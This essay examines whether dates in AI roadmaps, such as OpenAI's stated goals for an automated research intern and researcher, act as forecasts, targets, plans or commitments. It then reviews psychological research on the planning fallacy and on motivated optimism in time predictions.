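# When Forecasts Double as Commitments in AI Development Roadmaps

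## Forecasts, targets and commitments: what a stated date claims

AI companies often publish dates for future work, such as the month in which they expect a new capability or the quarter by which they mean to finish a safety measure. Outsiders treat these dates as predictions. Employees work towards them, and investors, customers and governments sometimes hold the company to them. A date chosen for one of these uses can be a poor fit for the others, and companies seldom say which use they intend.

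In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI gave September 2026 as the date for an AI system able to do the work of a research intern and March 2028 for a full AI researcher. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the dates the next day in a post on X, which *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces. Altman called them "internal goals" and added, "We may totally fail at this goal". He wrote that he was publishing them anyway because the possible effects were so large that openness was in the public interest.

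The post reads as a statement of aims, but OpenAI (2025) had described the dates in several other ways in the livestream. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, introduced them as "currently how we plan and organize" and said that the company might be quite wrong about them. Altman thought the intern "plausible" by September. He said "we may be totally wrong", then immediately added that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". Later, answering questions, he spoke of "our intention, our goal". Altman thus spoke of the same two dates both as predictions that could be wrong and as goals that the company could miss.

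### Predicting and intending

An example from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) helps to distinguish such wordings. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. In the version in Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, both lists read beans, butter, bacon and bread. If the shopping bag holds pork chops and no bacon, the detective can correct his list by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops". The shopper can't fix his mistake that way, because his list wasn't wrong. Searle named this difference direction of fit. The detective has to make his words match the world, while the shopper has to make the world match the words. In Anscombe's phrase, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the shopper's mistake is "not one of judgment but of performance".

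"We will have an AI researcher by March 2028" could be a forecast or a statement of intention, and its grammar doesn't settle which. Anscombe told the two apart by how speakers justify them, since people support an estimate with evidence and an intention with reasons for acting. OpenAI's executives offered both. Pachocki cited evidence that current models could handle tasks that take people about five hours and that this span was growing fast. He also gave reasons for acting, since software interns could speed up OpenAI's own researchers, including those who work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people want them to). He said the company had anticipated the growth in task length and made plans around it, so the dates seem to have begun as a forecast and become a goal.

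Searle also classified the things people do with sentences. Assertives, which he at first called representatives, commit the speaker to something's being true, as strongly as a solemn oath or as weakly as a guess. Commissives, such as promises and vows, commit the speaker to a future action. Directives are attempts to get someone else to act. Announcing has no class of its own because it is a way of performing these acts, so whoever announces something must also be stating it, ordering it or promising it. A sentence can belong to more than one class. A chief executive who publicly states an internal goal is both informing the public and instructing his staff.

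### Four kinds of dated statement

A forecast is a statement of what the speaker believes will happen. It is wrong if events turn out otherwise, though judging a forecaster who gives probabilities takes a longer record. If the things she rates at 70% happen about seven times in ten, she is well calibrated, and a single miss proves little. Her listeners may complain if she did not believe the forecast or made it carelessly, but not merely because it failed. Forecasts are easy to revise, and she should revise hers whenever the evidence changes and say that she has done so.

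A target is a result that the speaker is trying to reach by a date, perhaps without expecting to. Missing it is a failure of performance, so the natural complaint is about effort or competence, and the people entitled to make it are those who supplied the means, such as staff, directors and shareholders. An outsider can complain only that the company was never really trying. A company can honestly drop a target because the result is no longer worth the cost or because a better aim has come up. But it is dishonest to miss the date, set a later one and talk as though the later one had been the aim all along.

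A plan is a set of intended steps around which people organise their further decisions. On Michael Bratman's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, plans are partial and people fill them in as they go. People also resist reopening them, because a plan that changes every week is no use for coordinating with colleagues or with one's own future self. Bratman holds that a planner's intentions should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, and should include the necessary means. A plan can therefore be faulty on the day someone writes it. A schedule with a March launch and no chips for the training run is a bad plan even if the developer later gets the chips by luck. When a plan slips, the people with a grievance are those who arranged their own work around it, and they need early notice and a reworked schedule, not just a new date. Since planners have good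 reason not to reopen a plan whenever they learn something new, a planning date will often not reflect the planner's current estimate, even when nobody is trying to impress anyone.

A commitment is an undertaking that others may rely on and may hold against a speaker who breaks it. According to Searle, a speaker always commits to doing something. Someone who promises that Henry will be here on Wednesday promises to make sure that Henry comes. Similarly, a company that commits to a capability by a certain date promises to bring about something it only partly controls.

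A promiser is obligated only to the people promised, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), which also quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that the promisee gains a temporary authority over the promiser in that matter. The promisee may complain even if the breach did her no harm, since on T. M. Scanlon's view, as the course notes in Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023) explain it, the duty does not depend on her having done anything in response to the promise. The promiser cannot revise a commitment alone, but he can explain himself and ask for release, preferably before the date. When a company publishes a promise to everyone on its website, it is often unclear who could grant that release.

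In the same livestream, Altman distinguished commitments from hopes when discussing computing infrastructure. He said OpenAI's "commitments" came to a little over 30 gigawatts and about $1.4 trillion, but he said "we're not committing to this yet" about a more ambitious idea, building the capacity to add a gigawatt every week. By that standard, the two research dates were targets, not commitments. OpenAI also used them for planning and backed them with a weak forecast. Press coverage omitted much of this. The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki. Bellan (2025) used "will have" in the title, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, but wrote in the text only that the company was "tracking toward" it.

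### Hard cases

Suppose a company sets a target that it gives a 30% chance of meeting. Some philosophers would doubt that it intends to meet it. Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do A, but I might not do it", and those who think that intending involves believing tend to say that such a speaker intends only to try. Donald Davidson's counterexample is a man making ten carbon copies as he writes. He may not know that all ten are coming through, but if they are, he is making them intentionally. A research company is more like Davidson's man than like someone who intends only to try. A long-shot target is honest as long as the speaker gives the odds with it, and listeners can then check the target and the forecast separately. Altman warned people to keep other plans open when he said "we may totally fail", but he didn't tell them whether the odds of success were nearer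 30% or 80%.

The odds also determine how far apart different kinds of date lie. Let F(t) be the probability, in the company's own judgement, that it finishes by date t, and suppose for illustration that F is 0.3 at March 2028, 0.5 at December 2028 and 0.9 at June 2031. March 2028 is then a stretch target, December 2028 is the median forecast, with the work as likely to finish early as late, and June 2031 is a date the company might responsibly promise. One belief thus produces dates more than three years apart. A company that published only targets it had a 30% chance of meeting would miss about seven in ten of them, so its slip (the actual completion date minus the stated date) would usually be positive even if its forecasting contained no error.

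A promise that the speaker expects to break is a harder case. Searle's condition for a sincere promise is that the speaker intends to keep it, and it doesn't mention belief. So a manager who fully intends to deliver a safety report by June, knowing that her last five were late, is not lying, though it is less clear whether she is being responsible. Many ordinary promises raise the same question. *The Promising Puzzle* (Brinkerhoff, 2021) gives the examples of promising to stay faithful or to quit smoking. *Promising against the Evidence* (Marušić, 2013) defends such promises. It argues that when the outcome is up to us, our reasons for acting partly determine what it is rational for us to believe, and that we can sometimes rationally believe we will do something even when the evidence suggests we may not.

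D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, disagreed. They argued that a responsible promiser does not invite others to rely on her when the evidence points to a significant chance of failure. Instead, she promises to try, which alerts the other person to make contingency plans. If she has a specific explanation of why her case differs from the usual one, she is not promising against the evidence. They allowed exceptions, such as telling a frightened child in a burning building that you will certainly catch her. They also allowed that someone who is only deciding what to do may be wise not to focus on the odds, since dwelling on them can weaken her resolve.

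For companies, D'Cruz and Kalef have the stronger argument, because Marušić's defence covers only what is up to the speaker. A company largely controls whether it publishes a report, but not whether a training run produces an AI researcher. D'Cruz and Kalef's allowance for people who are still deciding also suggests one way problems start. A founder may need to ignore the odds to keep going, and may then give the same date to outsiders who will rely on it when they spend money.

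Suppose an executive forecasts a date at every meeting for two years, while staff turn down other jobs and suppliers pour concrete. The forecast is still not a promise, because he never committed to meeting the date. But Liberman (2020), agreeing with Scanlon that expectations matter, holds that we also have duties not to mislead people and not to let them rely on us to their detriment. Once the executive sees that others are relying on his date, he owes them a prompt warning if his estimate changes, but not delivery. The sums at stake can be very large. In the livestream, Altman called OpenAI's research goals "plausible", and minutes later said that if the research came to fruition, "which we think it will", the company would need much more than its $1.4 trillion of infrastructure.

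"On track for March 2028" sounds like a forecast, but the speaker runs much less risk of being wrong because the phrase describes the present. It works like the progressive tense. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person hit by a car at the kerb was crossing the road, even though he never got across. OpenAI used a similar phrase in *Research acceleration* (2026), the post in which it said that it had reached its intern goal. The company wrote that it was "making strong progress toward" an automated researcher by March 2028. If no such researcher exists by then, the statement may still have been true when OpenAI published it. Outsiders can check "on track" only if the company has said beforehand what should exist by now.

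### Frontier labs and their safety frameworks

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The dates they announce deserve more scrutiny than most companies' because each lab is working on a capability and the protection against it at the same time, and it matters which arrives first.

Several frontier labs have published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models, such as help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework.

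These documents center on capability thresholds, which are defined levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI reported that preliminary evidence in August 2026 suggested its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework. The company then restricted Astra to research environments with higher security, and its processor allocation to models of that class fell by a further 59.2% in the following week.

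A lab can make a promise without a date by tying it to a capability threshold. Instead of "we will have these safeguards by December", an if-then commitment says "if a model can do X, we will have Y in place". Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company later abandoned, was of this type. If-then commitments are attractive because a lab can make one without guessing when X will come, but it still needs a forecast of its own progress to keep it. If Y takes a year to build, the lab must start a year before X arrives, so a lab that expects X later than it arrives will start on Y too late.

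### The claim to test

If forecasts, targets and commitments are judged by different standards, a date that must also motivate or persuade people will tend to differ from the speaker's best estimate. A manager who wants more effort may set a date the team will probably miss, as may a company trying to attract investors. A company that fears a reputation for lateness may instead add a margin for delays. These pressures could also cancel out, leaving the published date equal to the estimate by coincidence.

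Announcing a date can also change the outcome. The philosopher David Velleman has described intentions as expectations that help to fulfil themselves, and a lab that publishes a date may reassign people and computing power to meet it. A fair assessment therefore compares the result with what the speaker privately expected, taking into account the announcement's effect. Outsiders almost never see that expectation. They see the published date and the delay, and a run of late results fits an over-optimistic forecaster just as well as an honest one who publishes targets with a 30% chance of being met.

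## The planning fallacy: why people expect to finish too soon

People can expect to finish their work too soon even when they try hard to be accurate and have nobody to impress. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this error the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report that they published as an article in 1979. They observed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long their projects will take, even after missing many of their own schedules. They attributed some cases to wishful thinking, but noted that the error is also common when underestimating carries a penalty.

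Someone who commits the planning fallacy finishes late after expecting her own task to go to plan, despite knowing that most similar tasks ran late.

### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky divided a forecaster's evidence into singular information, about the case at hand, and distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. Psychologists now say that a planner takes the inside view when she works from the details of her own project, and the outside view when she starts from the record of similar projects.

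The inside view tends to produce early dates because planners leave out problems that are each unlikely, and these small risks add up. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather allows work to continue. Suppose a project has ten possible problems, each independent of the others and each with a 10% chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so a planner who leaves them all out will run into at least one about two times in three.

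Planners who know that projects tend to run late often add a margin for delays. According to Kahneman and Tversky, the margin is rarely big enough, because people adjust from their original date and stop too close to it. The outside view avoids this problem by basing the estimate on how long similar projects usually take. Planners then don't have to foresee specific delays, such as a strike, because the durations of past projects already include delays of this kind.

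A planner usually has both sorts of evidence, and Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine them. She picks a class of similar projects, finds its average outcome, makes her own estimate from the details, and judges how well estimates like hers have predicted outcomes in the past. Then she moves her estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

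The correlation between predictions and outcomes, ρ, is 1 for perfect foresight and 0 for none. If a planner expects a project to take 12 months, similar projects averaged 24 and ρ is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 16.8 months. Kahneman and Tversky said that they had not tested the procedure systematically. It is meant for estimates that are too extreme, and it does not fully correct the estimates of a group of planners who are nearly all too optimistic.

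### The thesis students

The best-known test of the planning fallacy is in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing honours theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They asked each student to predict, as accurately as possible, when they would hand in the thesis. They also asked for the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

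| What the students predicted | Average prediction | Share who finished by their date |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Most accurate prediction | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, more than three weeks longer than they had predicted. This understates the delay, because the averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. About half the students missed even their worst-case dates. A date that assumes everything goes wrong should almost never be too early, but theirs were roughly median forecasts.

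Many students finished within five or ten days of the date they had predicted, and some finished far later, but almost none finished much earlier.

Still, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. In the researchers' later studies, the correlation ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect to finish too soon and still know which of her tasks will take longest, and anyone who knows her usual error can still use her forecasts.

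Students seem to believe their predictions, rather than just reporting the date they hope for or trying to look good. Buehler and colleagues asked 104 other students to name two tasks they meant to finish in the coming week, such as an essay and a bicycle repair, and to predict when they would finish. Telling some of them that the study was testing the accuracy of their predictions made no difference to the bias. On average, the students felt 74% sure of finishing their academic task by the time they gave, but only 37% of them did.

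Many of the academic tasks had a deadline set by someone else. Students with such deadlines expected to finish in 5.9 days on average but took 11.0, shortly before the average deadline of 12.9 days. About 81% met the deadline, but only 39% met their own prediction. Their finishing times followed the deadline closely, although their forecasts had little connection with it.

### What planners think about

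In a third study, 78 students said aloud whatever came to mind as they predicted when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work and 3% were about what might get in the way. Another 7% were about past projects, nearly always ones that had gone well. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's account, though the few students who mentioned the past were not measurably more accurate.

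When asked, most of the students could remember finishing late. But they blamed temporary, unusual causes more often for their own lateness than for a friend's. Someone who missed a deadline because her computer broke has no reason to expect the same problem next time, although something else may well go wrong. Buehler and colleagues acknowledged that the students chose which episodes to describe, so they may have picked ones that really were exceptional.

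If planners neglect the past, reminding them of it might help. In the fourth study, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group made predictions without any reminder and finished an average of 1.3 days later than predicted. A second group first described how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments, and still finished 1.0 day later than predicted. A third group also recalled this history, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they ran as close to the deadline as usual, and wrote a plausible account of how that could happen. They finished an average of 0.1 days later than predicted, and 60% finished by their predicted time, compared with 29% of those who had no reminder.

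Yet the third group's individual predictions were no more accurate. They were too early or too late by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 days for students without a reminder. The exercise had made enough students too pessimistic to balance those who remained too optimistic. Removing the bias in this way would help an organisation that runs many projects, because its estimate of the total workload would be about right, but it would help someone waiting for one particular project much less.

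Buehler and colleagues also had other students predict when members of the group without a reminder would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days, while the students doing the work had predicted 5.5. The actual average was 6.8. Nearly half the observers mentioned the person's past record, compared with 2% of those doing the work, and observers thought of possible obstacles about four times as often. They avoided the planning fallacy but overestimated the time by 1.7 days. An outsider therefore has some reason to distrust a developer's date, but the outsider's own date isn't necessarily more accurate.

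### Imagining what could go wrong

A common piece of advice is to picture a project going badly before naming a completion date. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tested this advice in a series of experiments reported in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*. In the first, students with an assignment due within three weeks each wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would complete it. The realistic accounts were nearly as optimistic as the best cases. Independent raters scored them 7.4 for optimism on a ten-point scale, compared with 8.5 for the best cases and 2.7 for the worst cases.

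Students who wrote a worst-case scenario said they would finish after the deadline if that scenario came true. They then predicted when they would really finish, and their dates averaged 1.4 days before the deadline, about the same as the other students' dates. Two-thirds of all the students finished later than they had predicted. In further experiments, students wrote several scenarios in different orders, and the pessimistic ones still had no detectable effect on their predictions. In two of these experiments, students would have been more accurate if they had used the dates from their pessimistic scenarios.

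People may have disregarded the worst cases because they generally found them implausible. To test this, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 98 students to write a hopeful or gloomy story about filing their tax returns, and to make it either likely or unlikely. Students expected to file earlier when their hopeful story was plausible, but the plausibility of a gloomy story had no effect. Other students then read the same stories and predicted when the writers would file. Those who read hopeful stories expected the return about 22 days before the tax deadline, compared with about 6 days for those who read gloomy ones.

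The researchers concluded that people discount bad scenarios about their own work because they want to finish early and believe they can overcome any obstacle. That is plausible, although the readers also knew less about the writers than the writers knew about themselves. The wish to finish early is private, and a person can have it while sincerely trying to be accurate. The result also helps explain the tutorial experiment. Writing a story about finishing late does little by itself, so tying the story to their own record probably helped the students who lost their bias there.

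Planning backwards has worked better. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, had people start from the finished task and list the steps back to the present. In all four studies, this led people to predict later finishing times than planning forwards or in any order they liked did. Only the fourth study compared predictions with actual finishing times. Its participants chose real projects with firm deadlines in the next two weeks, and 125 reported finishing. Those who planned backwards finished 0.18 days later than predicted, compared with 1.93 days for forward planners and 1.21 for people given no instruction about order.

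Wiese and colleagues suspected that working backwards interrupts people's usual tendency to imagine everything going smoothly. Starting at the deadline may also just move the prediction closer to it. Their measures in the fourth study didn't show which explanation was right. Either way, the method works only if the planner knows what the finished work looks like and can name the steps that lead to it. More detailed planning is not a safe substitute. In the earlier research they reviewed, breaking a task into parts had mixed results, and a detailed plan sometimes made the bias worse.

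### Memory as a rival explanation

Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people know how long earlier tasks took but fail to use that knowledge. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, proposed that people do use their memories, but the memories are wrong. If you remember a three-hour job as taking two hours, you will allow two hours for the next one, however carefully you think back.

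The researchers tested the idea by giving people correct figures. Before counting paper or writing an essay, students in two experiments learned how long they had taken on a similar task. In a third, people approached in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades learned how long others had taken on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three, whereas relying on recollection had at best removed the tutorial students' bias.

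The memory account also fits an exception to people's tendency to expect to finish too soon. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People overestimated the duration of tasks that took less than about two minutes and underestimated longer ones, both when remembering a task and when predicting it.

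Other evidence is less favourable to the memory explanation. Thomas and König (2018), in *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, had students correct the formatting of a seven-page essay. A week earlier, the students had either done the same task or built a toy castle. Across three experiments, those who had already formatted the essay made less biased predictions. But if faulty memory were the main cause, telling students exactly how long the first task had taken should have reduced the bias, and it did not.

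Part of the disagreement is that the experiments measured different things. The memory researchers mostly asked how long people would spend working, whereas Buehler and colleagues asked when people would finish, which also depends on interruptions, other duties and procrastination. The participants in Wiese and colleagues' fourth study predicted 17.4 hours of work and did 17.3, yet finished about a day later than they expected. The tutorial students' optimism also can't be explained by people remembering past tasks as shorter than they were. Those students remembered finishing past assignments about a day before the deadline, and would have predicted too late a date if they had relied on that memory.

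For finishing dates, then, neglect of the record looks like the better explanation. *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020) supports this with two studies involving 322 participants. On average, they believed they usually finished projects slightly later than predicted, but knowing this did not make their next prediction less optimistic. In four further studies, Friesdorf had people recall how late comparable projects had been, a version of reference-class forecasting. This reduced the bias in three of the four.

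### Research with no close precedent

These experiments all involved familiar work. The students knew what a finished thesis was, and earlier classes had finished theirs. Kahneman and Tversky's example of a nearly unique problem was predicting when an effective cure for leukemia would be found, where a forecaster has little except singular information. OpenAI's goal of a full AI researcher by March 2028 is similar, because there is no record of how long earlier automated researchers took to build.

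The argument about small risks adding up still applies, probably more strongly, since a plan for new research will leave out steps that nobody has thought of yet. The experimental results are less certain to carry over to large teams, because most of the experiments tested people working alone. Buehler and colleagues did cite an older study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long teams would take to overhaul power-station equipment, but such overhauls are much more routine than research.

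When development projects seem too different to compare, Kahneman and Tversky suggested predicting the percentage by which costs will overrun instead of the costs themselves. Even when two technologies have nothing in common, the people planning them make similar mistakes. The same approach can improve predictions of time. The thesis students predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5, which is 64% longer. Applying the correction formula to their average prediction, with the class average of 55.5 and a correlation of 0.77, gives only about 39 days. Based on the 64% overrun, a student in the next year's class who predicts 30 days should allow about 49.

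A lab could do the same with its own earlier dates, even if its current project is new. It would have to choose between its record on one type of work, which may contain only a few cases, and a larger set that might mix product launches with open-ended research. Some research projects also never succeed, so they have no overrun to average. It is safer to count how many projects were complete by their stated dates, because that figure takes the failures into account.

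The planning fallacy affects people who predict by going through their own plan. Pachocki justified OpenAI's research dates partly by the growing length of the tasks that models could complete. Extending a trend like this is closer to the outside view, and because trends can speed up or slow down, the resulting date could be too early or too late. A date for a safety report or a security upgrade is more likely to come from a list of steps that busy people have to fit around other work, which is how the thesis students made their predictions. So even when forecasters are honest, there is reason to expect dates for safety work to slip more often than dates for capabilities.

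## Early dates as a source of motivation

Some people name early dates on purpose, unlike the students who misjudged their theses while trying to be accurate. A team leader who expects a job to take a year may announce nine months because she thinks the shorter date will make everyone, including her, work harder. If she is right, announcing her best estimate instead would make the forecast more accurate but slow the project.

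She could also be wrong that an early date speeds up the work, so her motive and her results have to be established separately. Psychologists and economists have tested both, mostly with small tasks. Their evidence is fairly convincing that people's motives lead them to predict shorter times, but much less convincing that predicting a shorter time makes the work go faster.

### Optimism about hard tasks

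In *Counteracting Obstacles with Optimistic Predictions*, Zhang and Fishbach (2010) tested whether people use optimistic predictions to motivate themselves. They told some students that a task would be hard. These students predicted better results than the others did, although someone who only wanted to be accurate would expect to do worse at a harder task. They also persisted longer, but only if they had made a prediction beforehand.

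When the researchers stressed accuracy, the pattern reversed, and students facing a hard task predicted worse results. So they could make a sober estimate when they thought accuracy was the goal, but otherwise they seem to have used the question to encourage themselves. A chief executive who has to name a date for something nobody has built is in a similar position, and interviewers rarely make clear whether they want encouragement or an estimate.

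Persistence is different from speed, since a student who keeps working on a puzzle for longer may just take longer to solve it. Persistence could still matter a lot in research, because abandoned projects never finish. An optimistic date might keep people working on a project without making them finish anywhere near that date.

### Paying for speed and for accuracy

If people name early dates because they want to finish early, then giving them a reason to hurry should shorten their predictions. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) tested this in *The Role of Motivated Reasoning in Optimistic Time Predictions*, starting with tax returns. They telephoned households and compared people who expected a refund with people who expected to owe money. According to the summary in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008), people expecting a refund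 finished their returns about 12 days later than they had predicted, and people expecting to pay about 4 days later. The two groups' actual filing dates differed by only 3 days, which could have been chance. The prospect of a refund seems to have changed people's predictions more than their filing dates.

People who are due refunds may differ from other taxpayers in many ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment with anagrams. Students solved two practice puzzles, which took 5 to 7 minutes each, and then predicted how long another would take them. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group for finishing quickly. They paid another group for speed and for accurate predictions, with $2 for a prediction within a minute of the actual time and $4 for one within 30 seconds.

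*Cognitive and Motivational Factors Influencing Time Prediction* (Byram, 1997) reports a similar experiment with origami. Participants in one group each received $3. In the other group, the fastest quarter received $4, the next quarter $2, the next $1 and the slowest nothing.

| Task and payment | Predicted minutes | Actual minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anagrams, no pay for speed or accuracy | 6.3 | 6.4 |
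| Anagrams, pay for speed | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Anagrams, pay for speed and accuracy | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Origami, flat payment | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Origami, pay for speed | 5.0 | 7.8 |

The anagram figures are averages, some of them approximate, and the origami figures are medians. Paying for speed reduced the predicted time for the anagrams by about two minutes but the actual time by only one minute. It reduced the predicted time for the origami by nearly three minutes, while the actual folding time fell by one minute, a change that was not statistically significant.

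The anagram students had no reason to exaggerate, because the researchers paid them for being fast, not for predicting that they would be. They apparently came to believe what they hoped. A few dollars for accurate predictions removed the bias, whereas telling students in the earlier research that their accuracy was being tested had made no difference.

Students paid only for speed expected to take 4.1 minutes, while those who could also earn money for accuracy expected to take 5.8. Both groups took about five and a half minutes. Money seems to have made students faster, but expecting to finish sooner had no noticeable additional effect.

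MacDonald (1995), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, got less clear results with similar puzzles. She offered $25 prizes to the three fastest students and the three most accurate predictors. In her first experiment, with 60 undergraduates, the speed prize had no detectable effect on bias. Students who could win it did not say they cared significantly more about speed, so the prize may have been too weak an incentive. The accuracy prize made the bias worse. Students competing for it took 7.9 minutes on average, compared with 5.6 for the others, and underestimated their times by about two minutes.

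That odd effect disappeared in MacDonald's second experiment, where the speed prize led students to predict shorter times and also to finish sooner. Students with a strong reason to hurry were more likely to dismiss their earlier times and expect to improve. Buehler and colleagues had found the same habits in students who had no prize to win, so a wish to finish early may strengthen the planning fallacy instead of replacing it.

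Together, the experiments suggest that a race will shorten people's forecasts more than the time they take to do the work. Frontier labs compete to be first with new capabilities, and they are seldom rewarded as much for predicting dates accurately.

### Changing the prediction alone

Paying people to finish sooner can change both their predictions and their effort, so it is a poor test of whether one causes the other. Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010), in *Finishing on time*, avoided this problem in four experiments. They used anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a starting point they are given, to lead some participants to predict early finishing times and others late ones. This let them test whether the predictions themselves affected behaviour.

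People led to predict an earlier finish finished earlier, but only on tasks they could complete in one continuous session. On tasks that needed several sessions, the induced predictions had no effect on completion times. The researchers inferred that a prediction helps people get started and that its influence fades over a long project with many stages.

This may also explain why optimism did so little for the anagram solvers. They were already at the puzzle and had a reason to hurry, so optimism could not make them start sooner.

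Building an automated AI researcher takes far longer than a single session, and the people doing it have already started. If the same pattern holds for organisations, a distant date for the whole project will do little to speed it up. An early date should help more with a short job that everyone keeps putting off, such as writing up the results of a safety test. Such jobs are best suited to a forcing function, a public goal meant to make an organisation prioritise neglected work. Anthropic has used some of its dated safety goals as forcing functions. A manager could also divide a long project into short pieces and set a date for each, though the experiments did not test that.

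A harder target may not change how well people expect to perform. In *Goals, Expectations, and Performance*, researchers varied people's goals and expectations separately in an online task that required real effort. They found that goals mostly reflected expectations. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, participants on average set goals they thought they had a 78% chance of reaching. When the researchers asked for more ambitious or more attainable goals, participants moved them up or down by about 25% and revised their estimate of their chances, but their expected performance hardly changed.

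Expectations did affect how much people did. Those who had practised on an easier version expected to do more and did more. Chicago Booth reports that among those who expected a harder task, about half did not try and the rest tended to give up early. The difficulty of the goal made no significant difference once the researchers took expectations into account.

These results are hard to reconcile with Zhang and Fishbach's finding that expecting a hard task made students more optimistic and persistent. The results may differ because of how people learned that the task was hard. Someone who is told that a task is hard can still decide that she will meet the challenge, while someone who has just struggled through a practice round has evidence that she won't. Research staff are usually closer to the second situation because they know how last month's experiments went. An executive who announces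 an earlier date without giving them more people or equipment may only persuade them that they will miss it.

Setting a goal can still help. Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger, in *Self-Set Goals Are Effective Self-Regulation Tools*, tested goals that people set for themselves in an online task and concluded that such goals work even though people are free to revise them. But Rezaei, Sonnabend and Westbrock (2025), in *Overconfidence and Goal-Setting*, suggest that goal-setting often disappoints because many people set overly ambitious goals to protect a flattering view of themselves.

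People also overestimate how much optimism improves performance. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, gave participants a practice test and then feedback designed to make them more or less optimistic about the real one. Observers estimated how much this would affect the participants' results. Optimism made participants persist longer, but it improved their performance less than the observers expected. The paper also cites an earlier experiment with 64 undergraduates, in which raising students' confidence led them to complete more word problems but not to get more of them right.

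Tenney and colleagues also asked when people recommend optimism. In one scenario, Jane has invested in a new business with a 65% chance of success. Participants recommended more optimism when Jane needed motivation to work hard than when she had to make decisions that depended on the odds, such as how to plan her other finances. This advice is sensible for Jane because she can change her outlook between activities. A company that publishes a single date gives it both to engineers doing the work and to investors who are still deciding, so it cannot follow the advice for both groups.

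### Optimism as a comfort

People may also be optimistic because it is pleasant. *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2016) presents a mathematical model of this idea, in which people suffer both from doing unpleasant work and from anticipating it. Expecting an easy task spares them some of the dread, but it also leads them to do too little at the start and too much at the end.

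To illustrate the simpler version from 2008, suppose a task takes 60 hours on average, spread over two weeks. Thirty of those hours are certain, and the rest is an uncertain amount that averages 30. The unpleasantness of a week's work is half the square of its hours, so a 40-hour week is four times as bad as a 20-hour week. The least unpleasant schedule is therefore 30 hours each week.

Now suppose the worker believes that the uncertain part will take only 10 hours. She expects 40 hours in all, does 20 in the first week and looks forward to another 20. On average, the second week turns out to need 40. If w is the number of hours she works in the first week, then, leaving aside random variation, her total unpleasantness is

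w²/2 + w²/2 + (60 − w)²/2

for the first week's work, the dread of the second week, and the second week's work. The dread depends on w because she plans to divide the work equally, so she always expects the second week to be like the first. With accurate beliefs, w is 30 and the total is 1,350. With her optimistic belief, w is 20 and the total is 1,200, the lowest possible. The work itself has become worse, rising from 900 to 1,000, but the dread has fallen from 450 to 200.

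In this model, a little optimism reduces dread much more than it increases the unpleasantness of the work. Working 29 hours and then 31, instead of 30 and 30, raises the unpleasantness from 900 to 901, while the belief that leads to this schedule cuts the dread from 450 to about 420. That is why Brunnermeier and colleagues describe the planning fallacy as optimal for the person who commits it, though not for anyone waiting for her work.

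In the model, a worker who expects to finish early does less in the first week because she thinks there is less to do. Paying her for speed should make her even more optimistic, which should lead her to put off more of the work.

Some evidence suggests that people are optimistic because it comforts them. During the 1974 oil crisis, Konečni and Ebbesen asked drivers queuing at a petrol station how long they would have to wait. Brunnermeier and colleagues report that the drivers estimated 19 minutes on average and waited 29. Optimism could not have motivated them to do anything, since the queue would move at the same speed whatever they believed.

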